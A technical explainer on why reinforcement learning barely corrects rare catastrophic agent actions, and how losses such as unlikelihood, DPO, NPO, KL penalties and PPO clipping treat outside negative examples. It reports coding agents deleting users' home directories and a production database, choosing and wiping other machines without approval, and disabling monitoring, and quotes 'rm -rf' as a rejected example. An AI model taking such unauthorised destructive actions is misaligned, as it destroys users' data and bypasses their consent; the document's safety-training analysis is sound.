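# Training AI agents against catastrophic actions that never appear in their own training runs

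## Why does reinforcement learning say nothing about an action the model never takes?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that executes the commands it writes, such as shell commands or database queries. The software returns the result of each command to the model, which then writes the next one. Each executed command is a tool call. Coding agents make most of their tool calls to read files, edit them and run tests, and nearly all of these calls are harmless or easy to undo. A catastrophic action is a tool call that causes severe harm that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a production database, the live database a business runs on.

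Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This corrects only what the model does during training, so an action it almost never takes there gets almost no correction. The action may still occur once millions of people use the model. One remedy is to train on examples of the action from red teams (people paid to provoke bad behaviour), weaker models, or transcripts edited to contain the mistake.

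### The Codex deletions of July 2026

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent was doing a cleanup task, and a sub-agent reviewing the work reportedly got the home directory's location wrong and ran a forced delete on the entire directory. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that the same model had deleted his entire production database, according to Slashdot.

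Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". According to his explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the deletions most commonly occur when the user has switched on full-access mode and runs Codex without either a sandbox (a sealed-off area that confines commands) or auto review (an automatic check on risky commands). The model tries to point HOME, the system variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary directory, but mistakenly deletes the personal folder. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI calls this extremely rare but says it should not happen even in the unprotected mode. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists the first countermeasures as a revised developer message, a nudge towards safer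 permission settings and additional safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes related behaviour that the company saw in internal use before release. A user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be gone. A model from Anthropic has also deleted the wrong files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

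### Policies, rollouts and advantages

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A language model's smallest action is a token (a word or part of one), which it chooses given all the text so far. The probability of a longer text, such as a tool call, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A small part of a tool call can determine whether it is harmful. For example, the command that deletes a temporary folder may differ from the one that deletes the user's home folder by a single variable name.

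A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions and their results. At the end, a test suite, a human or another model assigns a reward, typically a single number for the whole attempt. A reward of 0.7 could be good or bad depending on how the model usually does on that task, so training uses the advantage, which is how much higher or lower the rollout scored than a baseline, usually the average for the same task.

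The source of the rollouts matters a good deal, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by it. Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current model has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, such as human demonstrations, another model's outputs, or saved attempts by an older version. The source of off-policy text is called the behaviour policy, even when it is a person.

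The standard on-policy recipe rests on the policy gradient theorem, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, state in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\,Q_\pi(S_t,A_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for the average reward, $S_t$ and $A_t$ for the situation and the action at step $t$, and $Q_\pi$ for the total reward expected after taking that action in that situation. Training with this formula makes each action more likely in proportion to how well things go after it. In practice, training subtracts a baseline from $Q_\pi$, which turns it into the advantage and makes the estimate less noisy. The subscript on the expectation means that the average is taken over what the policy $\pi_\theta$ does, so an action counts only as often as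 the model takes it.

### The gradient on a rare action

The effect is easiest to see in the smallest possible case, with one situation, one choice among several actions, and then a reward. The model holds a number $z_a$, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If action $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, the average reward is $J=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$. Training moves each logit in the direction that raises $J$, so what counts is the derivative of $J$ with respect to the logit of one particular action $k$. Differentiating the softmax gives

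$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial z_k}=\pi(a)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k]-\pi(k)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=k]$ equals one if $a$ and $k$ are the same action and zero otherwise. Putting this into the sum for $J$,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=\sum_a r(a)\,\pi(a)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k]-\pi(k)\big)=\pi(k)\big(r(k)-J\big).$$

The bracket is the advantage of action $k$, and the factor in front is the action's probability. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 and the disastrous action earns −1. If the model takes that action one time in ten, the derivative is −0.18, a strong downward push. If the model takes it one time in a million, the derivative is −0.0000018. The action is equally bad in both cases, but the correction is a hundred thousand times weaker in the second. The probability never reaches exactly zero, because a softmax gives every action some positive share.

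That is the average over infinitely many samples. A real training run has a finite number, and there the picture is starker. When the model samples action $a$ and that action has advantage $A$, the update to the logit of $k$ is proportional to

$$A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k]-\pi(k)\big).$$

If the sampled action is $k$, the logit of $k$ changes by nearly the full advantage $A$. If another action is sampled, the logit of $k$ still changes by $-A\,\pi(k)$, so it falls slightly when that action did better than the baseline and rises slightly when it did worse. For an action with probability one in a million, this change is a millionth the size of $A$. It doesn't depend on how bad $k$ is, because the reward $r(k)$ doesn't appear in it, and an equally improbable harmless command would get the same change. If the baseline is the average reward of the sampled batch, the advantages sum to zero, so these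 changes cancel completely when $k$ was never sampled.

The action's *probability* can still change slightly, because the other logits are moving and the probabilities must sum to one. But when the pushes on the unsampled actions' logits cancel, this change multiplies the probability of every unsampled action by the same factor, whether that action is wiping a disk or printing the date.

Making the penalty enormous doesn't reliably solve the problem in a finite training run. With a reward of minus one million for the disaster, the expected derivative in the example goes back to about −1, so the penalty works in expectation. But most runs never sample the action and so get no correction. A few get one huge update, which may well damage the rest of the model.

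A better objection is that real networks use the same parameters to produce all the logits, so a penalty on an action that the model did sample also affects similar actions. A model that was punished in training for reverting a user's edits may also become less likely to delete the user's folders. Much of the safety of current agents in unfamiliar situations presumably comes from this generalisation. The objective does not guarantee it, though, and the GPT-5.6 case is not encouraging. OpenAI trained these models specifically to avoid overwriting data, and tests them by planting user changes in a workspace and checking whether those changes survive the task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoidance, against 0.88 for its predecessor GPT-5.5, though the scores may not be fully comparable because OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts. There were also the home-directory deletions,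 which closely resemble the behaviour that the training was meant to prevent.

### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

Yang and colleagues name two algorithms as dominant in current practice. PPO, proximal policy optimization, estimates the baseline with a second learned model. GRPO, group relative policy optimization, does without one: it has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ in the usual version is

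$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient from that group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This is true whether all sixteen attempts are flawless or all sixteen wreck the database and score zero. A group with mixed results produces a gradient, but if no rollout in it contains the catastrophic action, that gradient reflects only what separated the successes from the failures.

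Now suppose the rare event happens in one rollout out of $G$, while the others all score the same. The advantage of the bad rollout is then $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or about −3.9 for a group of sixteen. The size of the penalty doesn't affect this result, so a reward of −1 and a reward of minus one million give the same advantage. In the usual version of GRPO, a designer can therefore use the reward to mark a rollout as worse than the rest of its group, but not as catastrophic. Some variants omit the division by the standard deviation, and in those the size of the penalty does matter.

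A single such update also has a limited effect. If it lowers the action's logit by 0.4, the action's probability falls by a third, from one in a million to about 0.67 in a million. To lower it much further, the model would have to take the action again during training, which the update has made less likely.

### The arithmetic of sampling

If a single rollout has probability $p$ of containing the catastrophic action, then the probability that $n$ independent rollouts contain it at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is close to $1-e^{-np}$ for small $p$. The table compares a training run of 100,000 rollouts with ten million uses after release, assuming $p$ is the same in both.

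| Chance per rollout | Chance of at least one case in training | Expected cases in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

In the third row, nine out of ten training runs never include the action, but the model then takes it about ten times in public use. A developer would need about three million rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Not seeing the action in training is also weaker evidence that it is rare than it seems. If it never appears in 100,000 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 300 cases in ten million uses.

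### Rates in deployment

OpenAI uses what it calls deployment simulation to estimate how often a new model will behave badly in chat. It takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model rewrite the last turn, and uses an automatic grader to label the results. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. When it checked the method by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with that model's actual traffic, the simulated rates for disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

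Figures for agents are less precise. OpenAI ran a similar simulation on its own employees' coding sessions and rated misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI found more of these actions with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 and saw a similar increase in real internal use, though it described the absolute rates as low. It suspects the increase is partly because the newer model is more persistent. Reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task could plausibly produce such persistence, but OpenAI does not attribute it to that.

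OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. That ratio means little unless there were at least a few dozen flags, which would put Sol's rate above one in every few thousand tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train against misbehaviour that frequent, provided that the tasks provoke it and the grader notices it. But if an action occurs once in a million tasks, the same simulation has only about a 5% chance of showing it at all. The published numbers therefore describe the more common kinds of overreach, and the rates of rarer actions mostly have to be inferred.

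### Why an action may be missing from training

An action can be absent from the rollouts for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between how often a model reaches a given situation and how probable an action is once the model is there. The overall rate is the product of the two. A rate of one in a million can mean that the situation comes up in every rollout and the model errs there one time in a million, or that the situation comes up once in 10,000 rollouts and the model errs there one time in a hundred.

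The two models look the same in training, but after release one may cause far more disasters than the other. If the dangerous situation is a hundred times more common among real users than among training tasks, the model that errs in one of every hundred such situations will cause a thousand disasters in ten million uses instead of ten. The other model will still cause ten, because its error rate doesn't depend on how common that situation is.

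When the situation is common but the action is improbable, off-policy examples supply the sample that on-policy training would have had to wait for. The resulting update may still be too small to be useful, because the loss may again scale with the action's tiny probability. PPO and GRPO also weight off-policy text by an importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of the text divided by the behaviour policy's. This ratio is close to zero for text that the model would hardly ever write.

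When the training tasks don't include the situation that leads to a bad command, an off-policy example can supply it, because the transcript contains everything that led up to the command. It is often better to build the situation into the training tasks and let the model make the mistake itself. If the model made the mistake once in a hundred attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning would soon encounter it. Both methods require someone to think of the situation first, but off-policy examples are useful when it is too expensive or dangerous to build.

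The Codex deletions look more like the result of a situation missing from training than a one-in-a-million slip, because Sottiaux ties them so closely to full access without a sandbox. If the same error did occur in training, it was probably inside a disposable container, where losing the home folder would not affect anything a test suite checks. Rollouts with the error would then have scored as well as other rollouts, and if they finished the task faster or more often, training would have made the error *more* likely. A better grader would fix that without any outside examples.

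The last reason is that the action depends on something the model doesn't know about, such as a security flaw or an administrative interface it has never come across. The softmax still assigns the necessary string of tokens some probability, but one too small for the action ever to appear, however many people use the model. Off-policy examples have little to offer here, because there is no tendency to suppress, and a training transcript that spells out the action would teach the model something it could not have come up with. But the protection lasts only as long as the model's ignorance. An agent reads documentation, web pages and other people's code as it works, and any of these can describe the missing step, after which the action is at best improbable.

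## Which losses can push down an action taken from another source?

The effect of an off-policy example on the model's parameters depends on the loss. Each training step moves every logit against the gradient of the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the bad action's logit measures how hard the step pushes that action down. Under some losses, this push shrinks as the action becomes less likely, as it does in on-policy reinforcement learning. Other losses push almost equally hard on common and rare actions, and the difficulty with these losses is getting the push to stop.

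### A preference pair for an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent has found that the disk is 97% full, with most of the data under `/var`. Here are two things it might do next.

| | Next action |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Run `find /var -xdev -type f -size +500M`, which lists files over 500 megabytes, then ask the user which of them it may delete |
| Rejected | Run `rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql`, which deletes a directory and everything in it, in this case a live database |

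A preference pair is two responses to the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds such pairs for agents from two actions that start from the same state (the instructions, the conversation and the tool results so far). To find the rejected action, it samples four actions from the model being trained and keeps the most probable wrong one. This suits frequent mistakes, but four samples would almost never include a one-in-a-million deletion, so the rejected action in the disk-space pair has to come from another source.

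Suppose the model gives the chosen action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one a probability of one in a million, with nearly all of the remaining 0.8 going to a third option, clearing the package manager's cache. Suppose also that each update moves each logit by exactly the gradient. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes parameters that many situations share, so only the comparison between losses carries over to it.

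### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. In their tests, 43% of the short word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. For one unwanted token with probability $p$, the penalty is

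$$L_{\text{UL}}=-\log(1-p).$$

It is zero when $p$ is zero and grows without limit as $p$ approaches one. The derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p)=p.$$

The push from unlikelihood training equals the action's current probability. This works well against repetition, where the unwanted tokens are by definition too probable. In the disk-space pair, if we treat the whole tool call as one choice, the push on the deletion is one millionth, and halving its probability would take more than half a million updates. On-policy reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 gives almost exactly the same push on average, so unlikelihood training on an outside example makes the correction steadier without making it stronger.

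The loss can nevertheless work on text that the model didn't write. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory or compatible. They trained a dialogue model to follow the first sentence with a compatible second one and to avoid a contradictory one. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability of a token, so higher values mean less probable text. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, so the penalty did little damage elsewhere. The effect was smaller when the model saw a full dialogue instead of a single sentence, with the perplexity of contradictions rising from 35.9 to 63.5.

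However, these contradictions were not rare for the model. Before training, their perplexity was 12.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 8%. They were more likely than neutral sentences, whose perplexity was 36.7, so the unlikelihood loss had plenty of probability to reduce. The experiment is good evidence that the source of a negative example need not matter, but it provides almost no evidence about rare actions.

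Both groups combine the penalty with ordinary imitation of good text, and in the disk-space example the imitation lowers the probability of the deletion far more than the penalty does. If training raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.2 to 0.99, the other actions share 0.01 instead of 0.8, so the deletion becomes 80 times less likely. But so does clearing the cache, which was a reasonable action.

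### Minimising the log-probability

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the gradient of a text's log-probability by the text's reward. With a reward of −1 this amounts to minimising $\log p$, and the push on the unwanted action's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p.$$

For the deletion, that is 0.999999. In the example, one update makes the deletion more than five times less likely, and ten make it over a hundred million times less likely. The same updates raise the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so probability shifts towards clearing the cache only because it was already the most likely option (the squeezing effect).

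This loss keeps pushing $p$ down without limit, because the logarithm of $p$ goes to minus infinity as $p$ goes to zero, and the push grows towards 1 on the way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why on-policy training escapes this problem. When the model produces its own training data, a text that has become improbable rarely turns up again, so the pushing stops. Examples from a fixed outside set turn up in every pass through the data, however improbable they have become. Training can then keep improving the objective by driving a single example's probability towards zero, and Le Roux and colleagues warn that the logits go towards minus infinity until the model degenerates.

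They saw this when they trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems. The further the model moved from the policy that had produced the data, the more its accuracy fell under plain REINFORCE. (Their remedy is a weight that shrinks along with the model's probability of the negative example, which would also shrink the push on an action that was rare to begin with.)

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, found much the same thing. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned biographies of 200 fictitious authors and minimised the log-probability of some of them. When they tried to make it forget 1% of these fictitious people, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then worsened sharply. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers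 turned to gibberish.

Neither experiment involved tool calls, and in the unlearning experiment the unwanted text was probable at the start. The gradient suggests that rare examples would be at least as dangerous, because the loss pushes them down at full strength from the first step. A small number of updates might still be harmless and useful, but someone has to choose that number, and Zhang and colleagues found that the right stopping time varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

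### What a KL penalty changes

Developers often penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of itself. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, averaged over what the policy does. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

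where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

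$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, which leaves the deletion with a specific probability above zero. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of −1 for the deletion and a reward of zero for the alternatives, the deletion's odds against any alternative fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Its probability goes from one in a million to about one in 22 billion. Unlike in the usual version of GRPO, the size of the penalty matters, and a penalty of 2 would reduce the odds by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. $\beta$ matters just as much. At $\beta=0.5$, a penalty of 1 reduces the odds only about sevenfold.

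If the reference model gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the formula returns zero for that action, whatever the penalty or bonus. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but the software around the model can, for example by offering no tool that deletes files or by sampling only from the most probable tokens. Training then has no probability to reduce unless someone changes that software.

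A KL penalty doesn't make on-policy training any faster. Differentiating the new objective, whose value is $J_\beta$, with respect to the logit of action $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J_\beta}{\partial z_k}=\pi(k)\Big(r(k)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)}-J_\beta\Big).$$

The gradient is still multiplied by $\pi(k)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the logarithm is zero and the gradient is the same as without the penalty. The target probability for the deletion may be one in 22 billion, but a real training run would hardly move towards it.

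Adding the KL penalty to a loss that minimises $\log p$ on an outside example is not enough either. Removing a one-in-a-million action altogether changes the KL divergence by only about a millionth, while $\log p$ can fall without limit, so the penalty is always too small to stop the fall.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse a version that combines outside data with a finite target. They include the drift in each response's score, $r(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and subtract the average score of the responses to the same input. At the optimum, every response that the reference model can produce has the same score, so none of them is pushed up or down. For the disk-space pair with $\beta=0.1$, in a group made up mostly of zero-reward responses, the push on the deletion starts near 1, is about half that once its log-probability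 has fallen by 5, and reaches zero at a fall of about 10. The group must contain other responses, because the score of a lone response equals the average and the response gets no push.

This seems close to the right behaviour for a rare catastrophic action. But the argument is theoretical and assumes that an action always leads to the same next state. That holds for writing text but only roughly for tool calls, whose results can vary.

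### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at their method, DPO, by turning the formula for the best policy around. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

They then used the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which an annotator prefers response $w$ to response $l$ with probability $\sigma(r(w)-r(l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The unknown $Z$ cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the two models' probabilities, without a separate reward model and without sampling:

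$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin that the chosen response has gained over the rejected one since training began. The gradient raises $\log\pi(w)$ and lowers $\log\pi(l)$, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The part that comes from the rejected response therefore pushes its logit down by

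$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(1-p).$$

When both responses are options in the same softmax, raising the chosen one pushes the rejected logit down by a further $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,p$, for a total of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Chen and Yuille derive the starting value, $\beta/2$, for a pair of agent actions. This value does not depend on $p$, so the deletion gets the same starting push whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, regard this as a defect because DPO keeps pushing down responses that are already very improbable, but this is also the main reason to use it against catastrophic actions.

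With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, the first update in the disk-space example lowers the deletion's logit by 0.05, raises the chosen action's by 0.05 and leaves the third option's unchanged. After about 140 updates, the margin is 10, the chosen action's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.97, and the deletion's has fallen to about one in 4.5 billion. A probability of 0.2 can grow at most fivefold, which adds only 1.6 to the margin, so the rest must come from the deletion becoming less likely. This is a reason to pair a catastrophic action with a safe one that the model already favours.

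DPO loses the finite target of the formula it was derived from when annotators all agree. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that annotators pick the safe action only 73% of the time, and DPO trained on labels split that way would settle at a margin of 10. But every annotator would pick the safe action in the disk-space pair, and with unanimous labels the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

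DPO's push does fade as the margin grows, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. With $\beta=0.1$, the push falls to a tenth of its starting value only at a margin of about 29, by which time the deletion's odds against the chosen action have fallen by a factor of about six trillion. Chen and Yuille use a $\beta$ of 0.008 and reduce it further for long actions, which puts that point more than ten times further out on the logarithmic scale. In practice, the number of updates probably limits the suppression more than the loss does.

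A preference pair also doesn't record how much worse the rejected response is. At the start of training, the loss pushes down the database deletion only as hard as a reply rejected for being too long, so a developer who wants to treat the deletion as more serious has to repeat the pair or give it extra weight.

Rafailov and colleagues did not design DPO for foreign examples either. In their standard recipe, the reference model produces both responses. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which narrows the gap between the model and the data. That helps with the chosen response in the disk-space pair, but the deletion remains as foreign to the reference model as before. Closing that gap would mean teaching the model to delete databases. Their experiments covered film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models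 of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Negative preference optimization

Sometimes there is a bad action and no obvious good one to set against it. Zhang and colleagues, looking for a replacement for plain log-probability minimisation, dropped the chosen response from DPO and rescaled what was left. The result, negative preference optimization (NPO), is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

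Its gradient is that of $\log\pi(l)$ multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(l)^{\beta}}{\pi(l)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)^{\beta}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start, so the first push is $1-p$, as in log-probability minimisation. The weight shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It depends on the response's probability relative to its own starting value, so an action that was rare at the start still gets the full initial push.

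*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits NPO's stability to its lower bound, which exists for any finite $\beta$. But the loss only approaches that bound as the probability goes to zero, so NPO keeps lowering the probability, more and more slowly. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under log-probability minimisation, but only logarithmically under NPO. If plain minimisation lowered an action's log-probability by one unit per update, 1,000 updates would lower it by 1,000 units. NPO with $\beta=0.1$ would lower it by about 53 in the same number of updates.

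The difference was large in the experiments with fictitious authors. When the task was to forget 10% of them, only NPO combined with continued training on the remaining authors achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping the model useful. The continued training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Models taught to answer "I don't know", including with a version of DPO, tended to give that answer to common-sense questions too. An agent trained on pairs where the chosen side always stops to ask could plausibly start asking when it doesn't need to, but these experiments tested question answering, not agents.

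### The gradients side by side

The table gives the push on the unwanted action's logit at three probabilities. The DPO columns use $\beta=0.1$ and show only the part that comes from the rejected response.

| Probability $p$ | Unlikelihood | Log-probability minimisation | DPO, at the start | DPO, at a margin of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.04995 | 0.0047 |
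| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.05 | 0.0047 |

How a column changes from top to bottom matters more than the differences between columns. A developer can multiply any loss by a constant, and AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used, largely cancels the overall scale anyway. No constant can fix the unlikelihood column, because a weight of one million would raise the push in the last row to 1 and the push in the first row to 300,000.

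These figures all treat the tool call as a single choice, but a model writes it token by token, so unlikelihood sometimes works better than they suggest. For example, a call made of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, yet unlikelihood pushes down every token with a strength of 0.5. If the call is rare because of one improbable token, such as the path in a delete command, unlikelihood barely affects that token and pushes hard on the predictable tokens that follow. DPO and log-probability minimisation do the reverse, because their push on each token is proportional to $1-p$, which is close to one for the improbable token and close to zero for the predictable ones. DPO also ignores any opening words that the two responses share, because their probabilities cancel in the margin. If the two commands in a pair differ only in the path,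 DPO therefore puts no penalty on the word `rm`.

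## When do importance ratios and clipping cancel a negative example?

Log-probability minimisation and DPO push hard on an outside example no matter how rarely the model would produce it. PPO and GRPO instead multiply the push from each example by an importance ratio, and they drop a negative example once that ratio falls below a limit. Whether an example of a catastrophic action has any effect therefore depends largely on which model's probability the training code puts in the denominator of the ratio.

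### Importance weights

Suppose a developer wants to know the average reward of the current policy $\pi$ but only has text from a behaviour policy $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y),$$

so an average over the behaviour policy's text, with each response weighted by the ratio $\rho=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, equals the average over the current policy's own text. The same trick works for the gradient. For an example with a reward of −1, the push on the unwanted action's logit becomes $\rho(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of the action.

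When a human editor deliberately writes the database deletion into a transcript, $\mu=1$. If the model being trained would take that action one time in a million, the ratio is one in a million, and so is the push. A red-team model that deletes the database in one transcript out of a hundred has $\mu=0.01$, which makes the ratio a hundred times larger, but the example appears a hundred times less often. The average push is one millionth in both cases, because importance weighting is designed to reproduce the on-policy gradient. As with the unlikelihood loss, the only benefit to the developer is a steadier push.

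For a whole rollout, the weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, which varies wildly. Suppose the current policy makes each token either 5% more likely or 5% less likely than the behaviour policy did, at random. After 10,000 tokens, the average weight is still 1, but the typical weight is about four in a million, and half of the average comes from about three rollouts in ten million. A training batch will almost certainly contain none of those rollouts. Cao and colleagues describe this problem, known as the curse of horizon, in which the variance typically grows exponentially with the number of steps.

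Most implementations therefore weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the tokens before it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one. Their substitute, MinPRO, takes less computation. It multiplies a token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it, so text that follows an improbable passage counts for less. This made training more stable on mathematics problems. In a red-team transcript, however, a single unlikely early token could weaken the penalty on the deletion at the end, even for a model that makes that deletion one time in a hundred once it is in that situation.

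### PPO's clipped objective

For a token with advantage $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. When $A$ is negative, the smaller of the two products is the one with the larger ratio, so the objective simplifies to

$$A\,\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon).$$

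When the ratio $\rho$ is above the limit of $1-\epsilon$, the push on the token's logit is $|A|\,\rho\,(1-p)$. Below the limit, the objective is the constant $A(1-\epsilon)$, so its derivative is zero no matter how negative the advantage is. With $A=-1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective is −0.9 at a ratio of 0.9, and −0.8 at every ratio of 0.8 or below. Negative examples have no upper limit, so a bad token that has become three times as likely gets a push about three times as strong.

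GRPO uses the same rule. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, separated the effects of the importance ratio and clipping by training a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Removing the ratio but keeping clipping made almost no difference to performance. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither, collapsed. So removing the ratio alone would not restore an example that clipping removes.

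### The source's probability or the model's own

For the edited transcript, the denominator is the editor's probability of 1, so the deletion's ratio is one in a million. That is far below 0.8, so the example has no effect from the first step. It would start to have an effect only if other training raised the deletion's probability to 80%. With the red-team model as the source, the threshold is 0.8%, or 80,000 deletions in ten million uses.

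Token-level ratios barely change this. If the editor's probability is 1 for every token, clipping removes the push on any token to which the model gives a probability below 0.8, and the push on the remaining tokens is at most 0.16. As with the unlikelihood loss, the penalty misses the improbable token that makes the command dangerous.

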